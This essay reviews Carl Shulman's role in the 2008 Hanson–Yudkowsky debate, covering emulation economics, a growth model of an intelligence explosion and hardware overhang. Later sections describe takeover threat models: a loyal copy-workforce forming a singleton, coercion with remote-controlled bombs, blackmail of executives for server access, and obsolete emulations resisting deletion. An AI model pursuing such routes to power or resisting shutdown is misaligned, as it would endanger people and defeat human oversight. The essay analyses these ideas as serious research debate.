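# Carl Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and His Part in the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate

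## What was the 2008 debate about, and where did Carl Shulman stand in it?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 about how fast machine intelligence would grow and who would control it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagreed about whether one AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and countries, as the gains from farming and industry had. Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, started from the technology Hanson preferred to discuss, software copies of human brains, but reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's.

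The debaters called the disputed event "foom". Also known as a hard takeoff, it is an intelligence explosion that takes hours to months instead of years or decades. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems or emulated people do the research that improves them.

The debate took place on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. It began in November 2006, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of its posts, according to its *About* page. Yudkowsky left for a sister site, Less Wrong, early in 2009. Shulman joined Overcoming Bias as a regular co-blogger in 2012, and he later explained his own model of an intelligence explosion at length in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

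The standard record of the debate is *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an e-book from Yudkowsky's institute. It makes minor corrections to the posts and reprints only the authors' comments, but readers' comments survive on the original blog pages. Some of those readers doubted that brain emulation would matter, since engineered minds might take the jobs first. The e-book opens with a post from 12 November, but Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dated the exchange more broadly, from June to December 2008. He was reporting on a live rematch. Its motion, probably the clearest statement of the dispute, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

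### Tools that improve tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to rapidly improve one another and to keep the best results to itself. It would stay hidden until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw before almost anyone that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years. The team did not take over anything, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his people dispersed. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and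 that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse does not design better mice by itself. He borrowed a number from reactor physics, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. When k is below 1, a chain reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's first self-sustaining pile, in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Engelbart's tools gave people a modest advantage in making the next tools, but people still did most of the work, so by this analogy k stayed below 1. An AI that could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with might push k above 1.

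Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was inexact, because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He also raised an awkward case, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, and even the rules for modifying rules, but its progress stalled. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person solve a whole class of problems at once. That may be right, but his argument then depended on a kind of machine that nobody had built.

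### What an emulation is

Whole brain emulation gave the two sides a more definite topic to argue about. Hanson cited Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the technology, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford that Hanson took part in.

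The project needs three capabilities:

- Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into manageable pieces and image them. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less, and the workshop settled on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
- Modelling. Software corrects the distortions in the images, traces the cells, identifies the synapses and cell types, and converts all this into the parameters of a mathematical model.
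- Hardware. A computer large enough to run the model then does so, perhaps faster or slower than the original brain.

Nobody knew how much detail the model would need. The roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants thought the model would need detail at levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

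The method is attractive because its builders can succeed without a theory of intelligence. They need to know what the brain's parts are and how each part responds to its neighbours, and the emulation should then think. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that this assumes there is a scale, somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, below which finer details don't affect the result. If no such scale exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

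The workshop deliberately left social and economic consequences aside. Hanson had been writing about those since 1994.

### "Emulations Go Foom"

Hanson's post of 22 November 2008 describes how investment in brain emulation might unfold. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage, even after allowing for its speed, has little direct value. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Spending a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success might therefore be a good bet for society, but Hanson doubted that anyone able to direct that much money would be persuaded. He expected dozens of groups to try once that 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars.

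Most of them fail within a decade, because few investors put up with ten years of losses, and their failures show the others what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. News gets out, and investors pour money into the race. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could quickly copy the successful approach. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

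The leader's main task is now to make its emulation cheaper. Its engineers cut corners in the software and check each time that the emulated person stays sane. They easily reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude, but further savings are hard to find. A few key insights bring large gains, but most of the progress comes from many small improvements.

Yudkowsky objected to this step because he did not see how engineers could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding it well enough to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that he was measuring the gain from a first version with far more detail than it needed. The roadmap gives him some support, since it predicts that early emulations will need a more fine-grained simulation than later ones because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out.

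In Hanson's scenario, sales begin when an emulation costs substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. Regulators, customers and employers may take months or years to adjust. The first group to build a working emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first seller may not be the first to reach very low costs. The winners become enormously rich, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, Hanson saw no way for the leader to get far enough ahead to take over.

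Once the market is thriving, owners assign their fastest emulations to priority work such as improving emulation software and computer chips. The whole world economy settles into a faster growth rate, as Hanson thought it had after the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He allowed that even faster modes of growth might follow within a few years. When readers asked whether the emulations would be slaves, he added a note that his conclusions did not depend much on whether they were slaves, debtors or free minds who rent their hardware.

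Hanson explains the size of a lead by how easily innovations leak to others. In his view, humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees cannot pick up human innovations. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so their leads were much smaller, and he expected the same of emulation projects. His one-year figure is a guess, though, and he supports it mainly with what he could and could not imagine.

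### Where Shulman came in

Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", which kept nearly all of Hanson's premises. He considered the moment when an emulation first costs less than the wages it can earn. He pointed out that the project can then also run another copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay to hire a new one. From then on, progress depends on how much computing hardware the project can get rather than on the supply of human experts.

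Hanson's scenario includes emulations that improve emulations, but only late, in an economy with many competing owners. Shulman moved that step earlier, to the period when only one project has the cheap design. An emulated engineer who runs a thousand times faster than a person would then get a thousand years of working time out of Hanson's one-year head start. The dispute is then about whether the project would spend that time improving emulations, and whether so much extra research would still produce large gains.

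The economist James Miller published a third post, "Billion Dollar Bots", on 22 November. He expected the first emulation to be slow and extremely expensive. He thought a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion of hardware at off-peak times for a thousand hours, enough to prove that the emulation worked. Everyone would then see cheap emulations coming years in advance, and governments would start to race.

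On 23 November Yudkowsky posted "Surprised by Brains", an invented dialogue in which a sceptic who has only ever seen natural selection refuses to believe that human brains could do anything much faster. The same day, in his second guest post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman asked why emulated workers would submit to deletion when better-trained copies made them obsolete. Hanson replied on 24 November in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". Yudkowsky set out his sources of sudden change in "Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . ." that day and in ". . . Recursion, Magic" on the 25th.

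The debate then moved away from emulation. Hanson and Yudkowsky list the next posts, in order, as Hanson's "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", Yudkowsky's "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" and "Total Nano Domination", and Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky". On 29 November Hanson posted "Total Tech Wars", which returned to the fear of a winner-take-all race that he had found in Shulman and Miller.

Calling Shulman Yudkowsky's ally may be too simple, though Yudkowsky did write under Hanson's post that Shulman had "said much of what needed saying". Before that, Shulman had described in a series of comments how a project with loyal emulations might end up as a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

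But in the same comment Yudkowsky put emulations in the "modified-human family" and denied that they were AI. He said they would be hard to improve, might go insane, and would resent exploitation. He did not count people merely running on faster hardware as an intelligence explosion, but he thought one might follow, because any technology that could make emulations a thousand times cheaper and keep them sane could also make them smarter.

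Shulman's argument can start without that upgrade, from ordinary human talent that the project can copy, speed up and direct at the right problem. He also thought development would continue beyond emulations. He asked Hanson when de novo AI would appear, and suggested that a million sped-up researchers might produce a superhuman one within a month. De novo AI, called "hand-coded AI" in the posts, is AI that engineers build or train without copying a brain.

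| | Hanson | Shulman | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which technology comes first | Emulation | Emulation, for the sake of argument, with de novo AI soon after | De novo AI |
| How fast growth becomes | The world economy moves to a new, much faster growth rate | An intelligence explosion inside one project, over days to months | An intelligence explosion inside one project, over hours to weeks |
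| How concentrated the gains are | Very unequal, but nobody takes over | One project, or the state behind it, could plausibly take control | One AI could outrun everyone else |
| What drives the outcome | Many small innovations that leak to competitors | Cheap copies of expert researchers, and the hardware to run them | An AI that rewrites its own thinking |

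## How would emulated researchers set off an intelligence explosion?

Shulman's argument begins at the point where copying an engineer becomes cheaper than hiring one. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" he supposed that a billion-dollar project might by then employ thousands of people of widely varying ability.

Copying also saves training time. Each human recruit needs time to learn an unfamiliar design, but an emulated engineer can study it at high speed, and the project can then make as many copies of the trained version as it needs. At a thousand times human speed, a year of study takes about nine hours. In a comment under Hanson's post, Shulman imagined a hundred years of study in eight hours, which implies roughly 110,000 times human speed. The project can also choose whom to copy, so its average engineer would be much better than its average human employee.

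He summed up the argument in four steps:

1. When an emulation can first do skilled work, such as designing emulations, for less than a comparable person's pay, a staff of mere thousands of people will still have been making substantial progress.
2. A sizeable share of the hardware then in existence will support a workforce orders of magnitude larger, and much better on average, which will go on making progress.
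3. Better emulation software makes that whole workforce more productive, so its payoff grows with the hardware base. With little hardware, diminishing returns may swallow each gain. With a lot, the gains feed on one another and cause an intelligence explosion.
4. The project could plausibly get that much hardware, either through nationalisation or by its own efforts.

Shulman supports the first step by arguing that the project got its costs down to that level through steady progress. This is reasonable, but cheaper computers may account for part of the drop. If a design has barely improved for five years and becomes cost-effective because chip prices fell, that is no evidence that the software still has much room for improvement.

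### The model

Shulman defined three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that the project has spent on improving the design. The hardware base, h, is the quantity of computing hardware it has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The number of researchers at work is then h times e, which is also the rate at which knowledge accumulates:

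ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run. More knowledge makes emulations more efficient, so the same machines can run more researchers, who add to knowledge faster.

He did not specify the function e(s). A simple choice is a power law:

e = e₀ (s/s₀)ᵃ

Here s₀ and e₀ are the starting values, and a, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If a is 0.5, the project must quadruple its total research to double its efficiency.

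Suppose, for illustration, that people have put 25,000 researcher-years into the design (5,000 staff working for five years) and that the project has hardware for 5 million copies. The copies can do the same amount of work in s₀/(h·e₀) = 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. With hardware for only 5,000 copies, the project would need five years.

| Returns to research (a) | Efficiency with hardware for 5 million copies | Efficiency with hardware for 5,000 copies |
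|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises about 101-fold in a year | Rises 1.1-fold in a year |
| 1 | Doubles every 1.3 days | Doubles every 3.5 years |
| 1.5 | Diverges in 3.7 days | Diverges in 10 years |

When a is 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every day, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. When a is 1, the doublings come at a constant pace. When a is above 1, the doublings speed up and the mathematical solution reaches infinity on a definite date, although no real project's efficiency will become infinite.

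The assumption of five million copies may be plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading AI developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs.

The same loop is now common in models of AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes models that calculate the size of the AI workforce by multiplying computing power, which is held constant, by efficiency. Ord prefers to call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", because the AI researchers don't become any smarter. The result is something of a lower bound, since they could also work on raising intelligence. Ord traces the idea back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers speeding up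 the computers they ran on. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months.

### What extra hardware changes

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need a different function e(s) for each value of h. Ten times as much hardware would then bring "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". His equation doesn't support this as it stands. Replace time with u = h·t, which counts hardware-years instead of years, and the equation becomes:

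ds/du = e(s)

The hardware base has dropped out, whatever function e(s) is, so two projects with the same e(s) follow the same path, and the one with more hardware follows it faster. The value of a determines whether growth slows down, holds steady or runs away. When a is 0.5, the small project in the table would need a thousand years for the 101-fold gain that the large one makes in one year. When a is 1.5, the small project also has an explosion, after ten years.

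The third step of Shulman's summary therefore needs something else that runs on calendar time, and rivals are an obvious candidate. If they are a year behind, as Hanson supposed, it matters a great deal whether the leader becomes 101 times more efficient in that year or 1.1 times, even though growth is slowing in both cases.

Shulman observed that a software improvement adds little to total research power when the hardware base is small. This is true while people still do most of the research. With 5,000 people and 50 emulated copies, doubling software efficiency adds 50 researchers, or about 1%, but with 5 million copies it almost doubles the workforce.

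Both points support a weaker claim than the one Shulman made. Enough hardware can make progress very fast in calendar time, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the value of a, which he did not estimate.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, thought that 10,000 people researching for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people researching for ten. Some insights are rare and don't come faster with more staff, and researchers must wait for an experiment's result before moving on.

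Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. Economists often allow for it by raising the size of the workforce to a power, λ, of at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The condition for runaway growth also becomes stricter, because a times λ must now exceed 1. With λ at 0.5, growth no longer diverges even in the most explosive row of the table.

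Shulman's partial answer is that the project can use its hardware to run emulations faster instead of running more of them. Running 5,000 engineers at a thousand times human speed should take about as much computing as running 5 million at normal speed, and the 5,000 need not divide the work any more finely than the original human team did. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations will probably run slower than a brain if computing power is scarce, and that signal delays mean the computers sharing one real-time emulation should be no more than about 300 kilometres apart. By the same arithmetic, the limit at a thousandfold speed is about 300 metres, which a single data centre could meet.

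Even fast engineers have to wait for tests, because each time they simplify the software they have to run the altered emulation long enough to see whether the person stays sane. Those tests also use hardware, but Shulman's equation allocates all of it to running researchers. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for extra experiments, research input has an upper bound however many copies the project runs, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows for AI.

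Waiting also rules out the literal infinity in the bottom row of the table. Ord proves that growth in discrete rounds can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

Efficiency must also have a limit. Suppose it can rise at most a thousandfold, roughly the "several orders of magnitude" that Hanson expected to come easily. In the example with 5 million copies, the project reaches the limit in 3.3 days if a is 1.5, in 13 days if a is 1, and in ten years if a is 0.5. It then has 5 billion copies on the same machines, so this limit is not very reassuring.

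Yudkowsky had doubted that the computing needed for an emulation could be cut even a thousandfold without a real understanding of the brain, and Hanson had pointed to the needless detail in a first version. The roadmap's estimates suggest how much computing that detail might take. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that modelling a brain's spiking neurons in real time takes 10¹⁸ operations per second. Adding the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell raises this to 10²², and adding the chemistry inside the cells raises it to 10²⁵. If the first team modelled the chemistry and a later one found that spikes were enough, the computing demand would fall ten-million-fold without anyone learning how thought works.

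This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but it helps Hanson more than Shulman. Such savings end at the coarsest level of detail at which an emulation still works, and the project may need most of them just to get the cost of a copy below a wage. Further gains would probably require the understanding Yudkowsky had in mind. Shulman could accept this, because he expected the emulated researchers to gain that understanding by experimenting on working emulations.

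### When the computers are ready first

Shulman reasoned that because an emulation would cost less than a high-end wage, a government could run "many millions of copies" at once on the nation's server farms. The price alone does not establish this, since at $100,000 a year each, 5 million copies would cost $500 billion a year. The project would need either an enormous stock of computers or an emulation that costs far less than a wage from the start.

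This condition is usually called a hardware overhang, though Shulman's post doesn't use the phrase. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. One system can then become many almost immediately. Without an overhang, the first system is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

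In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller described a case without an intelligence explosion. Even on $3 billion of rented computers, his first emulation might think at a tenth of human speed, so the thousand hours of computing he budgets for would give it a hundred hours of thought. Matching a single human engineer would take ten times as much hardware, worth about $30 billion. Nobody could start an intelligence explosion this way until computers became much cheaper.

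Hanson accepted that the order of events matters. In "Total Tech Wars" he wrote that the transition could go fairly smoothly if scanning and cell modelling were good enough well before computers were cheap enough. Emulated workers would then displace human ones gradually, as computer costs fell. But if one group suddenly made the last modelling breakthrough when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage, it "could gain enormous wealth, to use as they saw fit". Shulman's second step depends on this same situation, although Hanson conceded only the wealth, not an intelligence explosion.

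Two years later, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made the timing argument explicit for AI in general. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* took up a popular forecast that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. By Sandberg's account of their conference talk, they argued that an early singularity would be slower and more predictable than a late one. If the software is fairly easy, the first human-level AI appears as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it, which leaves little spare capacity for copies. The explosion then grows at first only as fast as the hardware does. If the software is hard, computers keep improving for years while researchers are stuck, so there is a large hardware overhang when the breakthrough comes. They thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

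Sandberg noted that the argument also applies to emulation if the neuroscience comes last. But there is a tension in the argument, because software would arrive late due to its dependence on rare insights that extra researchers do little to speed up, yet an overhang would supply millions of extra researchers for that kind of problem. Running them faster would help with the insights, but less with the experiments.

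In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how large an overhang might be. He generated 100,000 random scenarios for when the necessary hardware, scanning and neuroscience would arrive. Hardware came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy when emulation first became possible, since he thought an emulation at roughly that price could compete with a human worker. When hardware came last, a million dollars bought one at most. In the other cases the number was most often below a thousand, but in some scenarios it reached billions or far more.

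These figures depend heavily on the inputs. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of scenarios and neuroscience in 51%. He warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. Still, it shows that an overhang and Miller's gradual case are both real possibilities for emulation.

### Can the leader do research more cheaply than its rivals?

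Hanson first responded that Shulman's post "represents a basic economic confusion". A firm that can sell something for more than it costs to make becomes wealthy, but wealth gives it no special talent for finding the next source of wealth. Anyone else with money can invest in research.

Yudkowsky answered that the project would use emulations to make cheaper emulations, so whoever had the cheapest ones would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. If a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and customers would pay $100,000 a year to rent it, a project that uses the copy for research gives up $100,000 in revenue. The research therefore costs the project as much as it would cost a customer. Yudkowsky said that the leader still got its emulations "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that if buying wholesale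 from oneself were such an advantage, firms would merge into large cooperatives to get it, whereas real conglomerates usually do better when they break up.

Hanson is right that the copies cost money, but his argument assumes a market in which rivals can rent the same engineers. Shulman was writing about the period before any are on the market, when the leader can turn money into research by renting hardware and everyone else has to hire people. He added that even a firm interested only in profit has reason to delay selling. Because intellectual property is insecure, the firm would probably lose sole control of the design once it sold, and competition would then reduce its returns. A year of private improvement could make the design far more valuable. Hanson had predicted that the early revenue would be irresistible, so they disagreed mainly about how long the leader would wait to sell.

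Miller raised a different difficulty, about finance. He argued that if firm A has a cost-effective emulation and firm B does not, B can still raise all the money it wants on the capital markets, as long as investors expect it to earn good profits in the long run. He granted that A would get more revenue from each dollar, but he saw no financial constraint on B.

However, the supply of experts may limit B more than money does. With a billion dollars, B can hire 10,000 people at $100,000 each, if that many experts exist. For the same sum, A can run 100,000 copies of its best engineer at $10,000 each. Even if B borrowed ten times as much, it might not find enough experts to hire.

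Shulman replied by questioning whether the loans would be available at all. Lenders must expect to be repaid, and a firm that asks for the money may prompt a government to seize the technology. He had already considered borrowing as a way for the leader to get hardware. A firm planning its own intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, he wrote, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so its creditors would have to rely on its honour.

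## Would one project or government end up in control?

A firm has begun to escape the law once no court can force it to repay its debts. Shulman expected governments to foresee this and act before it happened, so his argument about speed was also about power. He made most of it in comments under Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom".

### A cartel of copies

Hanson had written that no leader could take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Shulman replied that copying is an easy way to build a cartel. Suppose the first project scans and copies a few experts who share an ideology. Its workforce grows from thousands of employees with assorted loyalties to millions who all start out with the same aims. The copies buy up computers in several countries, make themselves roughly ten times cheaper to run, and use their money and unity to lobby governments and strike deals.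 For physical work, they could get machines or coerce people into wearing cameras, microphones and remote-controlled bombs.

In a second comment, Shulman supposes that the leader is a state with a large share of the world's computing hardware. It scans only people who are clever, expert and loyal. It tests the copies' loyalty exhaustively, destroying some in the process, and regularly restores saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Copies then operate the military robots and watch the population, so rebellion becomes hopeless. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Other copies, running a thousand or a million times faster than people, improve the software, build infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton with the values of the national project.

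The last step is the weakest because Shulman didn't explain how better software would defeat other nuclear powers so quickly. He mentioned automated nanotechnology factories whose capacity might double in less than a week, but nobody had built anything like them.

Hanson doubted that the copies would be so united. He argued that a for-profit project would scan people who stay sane as emulations and can earn high wages, and that few of them would be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He granted that an economically powerful Stalin might run an emulation project, and suggested that everyone agree to avoid that.

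Shulman thought that libertarians, social democrats or utilitarians might run one the same way if they feared the alternative enough. The alternative was Hanson's free market in emulations, with wages below what a human needs to live and, later, a race into space that uses up most of the resources it reaches. Copies who understood this would have a reason to stay united for a time. Twins are also a loose comparison, because they have separate experiences from birth, while copies start with the same memories and the project can restart any that diverge.

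Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about how well a project could keep secrets. Hanson's one-year limit on the leader's advantage depends on leaks. Shulman answered that Google, the investment firm Renaissance and many armed forces had kept secrets for months or years when their members supported the goal. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, he wrote, because many nuclear scientists supported Communism, while counterintelligence against the Nazis went better. By that reasoning, a staff of copies chosen for loyalty should leak very little. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are impossible, only that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle whether a lead would last a month or two years.

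### Nationalise it, or let it sell

Shulman very much doubted that any US or Chinese president "who understood the issues" would leave such a firm in private hands. He thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Emulations would soon outnumber people, put nearly all humans out of work for good and upset the military balance. Since emulations would be the majority, democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. Even if the state left the firm alone, its chief executive might hesitate to sell, since the profits would be worth little if the sale destroyed the system in which they could be spent.

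Hanson saw emulation as similar to other new technologies. He argued that any technology that lowers costs displaces somebody, and that the effects of many new technologies add up to large changes. He thought firms and countries would adopt emulations because they would profit from them, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war.

Shulman called it absurd to suppose that the firm could proceed "unmolested", but he worked out what it would do. It could sell its emulations' work while keeping the software on its own computers. Fast emulations could produce books, music and computer games of extraordinary quality, which the firm could sell through the website of a company it had bought, without saying who made them. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and executives who control server farms. It would contact them anonymously and offer proof, such as a long original text on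 any subject, delivered moments after the request. It could then promise them "the Moon", persuade them, or blackmail them. Yudkowsky added that many information companies already kept their source code private and sold services.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson understood Shulman to say that a leading power would obviously gain by killing everyone else and keeping the universe's resources. He told Shulman that his comments "sound like crazy paranoid rants", compared him to Dr. Strangelove, and asked whether any social scientist found the claims remotely plausible. James Miller answered "Yes" and gave the example of ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them lives longest by killing the rest.

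Shulman said that Hanson had misread him. He had been answering Hanson's claim that self-interest would restrain the powerful. He argued that the powerful have a selfish reason to spare people they can tax or trade with, but that this reason disappears once human labour is worth less than the food a person needs. Altruistic reasons would remain. He expected most leaders to disarm their rivals and to kill only as needed to stop others from developing the same capabilities. An unstable arms race could end in treaties backed by inspection or in trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred the treaties.

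In his longer reply, "Total Tech Wars", published on 29 November, Hanson argued that anyone can describe a new technology as a war, because some people always gain more than others. He said a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", since each side must prepare for an enemy that will not compromise. He accepted that good evidence of such beliefs in others might force a country to respond in kind. But he warned that loose talk of total war could bring one about, and that governments had already wasted a lot of money on technology races they wrongly thought they had to win. He said anyone who thought emulation was different from other big technologies needed to explain why.

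Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three cases:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take over, even if participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
- Progress is steeper, so one participant pulls ahead if everyone hoards discoveries, but not if they share them.
- Progress comes in sudden jumps, so someone gets the option of taking over even if everyone has been sharing.

He argued that expecting total war can bring it about only in the middle case. This is a useful correction to Hanson, and it also matters for Shulman's treaties. Inspection can keep rivals level if discoveries arrive gradually, but it may fail if one laboratory can make the decisive discovery between two visits. Neither Hanson nor Shulman showed which case emulation belongs to.

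### What happens to obsolete emulations?

In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", posted on 23 November, Shulman used Hanson's own assumptions to argue against his peaceful emulation economy. Copying is so easy in that economy that emulations multiply until each earns barely enough to rent the hardware it runs on. A slightly more productive template can then outbid the others for hardware and replace them. Training makes this happen repeatedly, because an investor can pay to train one copy and then duplicate it. The untrained copies lose their jobs and, unable to rent hardware, cease to exist.

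Shulman imagined a Google server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialists in one programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, who know the new language work for less, and the Alices learn that Google will soon switch them off. They might submit, or they might use politics or violence to take some capital. Most other emulations might help them because they expect the same fate. The ability to fight often depends more on numbers, skill and access to weapons than on legal ownership.

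Hanson therefore faced a dilemma. If the Alices resist, the owners will probably lose the property that biological humans were supposed to live off. If the owners can make whole lineages accept deletion, a government or firm could use the same methods to build a singleton.

Hanson replied the next day, in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", that evictions would not need unusually obedient people. Ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. Owners might have to promise a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world, although cultures that avoided the expense would have an advantage. He also listed ways to prevent revolts:

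- fit the hardware with devices that track and disable it
- bring in better versions slowly, so that rebels find it hard to act together
- keep copies that will become obsolete at the same time on scattered machines
- train each clan in several skills, so that it outlives any one of them
- choose emulations that have never revolted, even in simulated tests
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and "pull the plug".

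Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and said this was his point, since Hanson's scenario implied powerful means of control. He argued that competition between tribes and states had in the past stopped anyone from holding back a more efficient way of life. But the number of independent powers was falling, and a leader in emulation would be tempted to use its early advantage to prevent the competitive outcome.

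Shulman then asked Hanson for the probability that a secret, government-run project with a six-month lead would establish a global singleton by these methods. If such a project could succeed, Shulman saw no reason to put the chance below 1%. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking work histories were not "remotely sufficient" for a totalitarian world regime, and that Shulman had to present his model of how one would arise. Shulman said that he had a detailed model but would need several posts to explain it. Hanson never gives a probability in the comments that the e-book reprints.

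The dilemma has a gap, because a group that wants to rule the world needs more from its copies than a landlord repossessing hardware needs from tenants. The copies must take risks for the group, with no higher authority to keep them in line, whereas the tenants only have to give up, and the landlord can rely on courts and police. The gap narrows if the police are emulations too, because someone must then ensure their loyalty. Whoever can do that already has much of what Shulman's national project needs.

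### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010) supplied part of the missing model in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In 2008 he had relied on a project that deliberately picks loyal templates. Now he argued that competition could produce the same result without anyone planning it, because willingness to die raises an emulation's earning power. This answers Hanson's point that profit-seekers would choose emulations for the wages they could earn.

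A company can save an emulated worker at peak alertness, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, so no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. The company can also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations who want to go on living won't agree to any of this, so the ones who do agree can outbid them for hardware.

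Some people may already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Shulman noted that the survey question concerned a person's successor, not copies who exist side by side, so it is only indirect support.

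Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware, and might treat them as routine deletions.

The same loyalty could make treaties work, and Shulman used it to explain how states could carry out the inspections he preferred. In his scheme, two states that distrust each other supply copies of their own trusted officials to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside a program whose code both sides can read. The team sends only short, public messages, which leave no room for codes, and regular resets to a saved state stop its members from carrying secrets home. Each member can raise the alarm independently. Shulman concluded that superorganisms increase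 the danger of a singleton with bad values but reduce the danger of unlimited competition, and that people should select and test early emulations with care.

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objected that shared values require large trade-offs. Evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty within a body or a team, but much less across a species or a nation. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, the group loses innovation, because copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind. Evolution has also long shaped people for loyal teamwork, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

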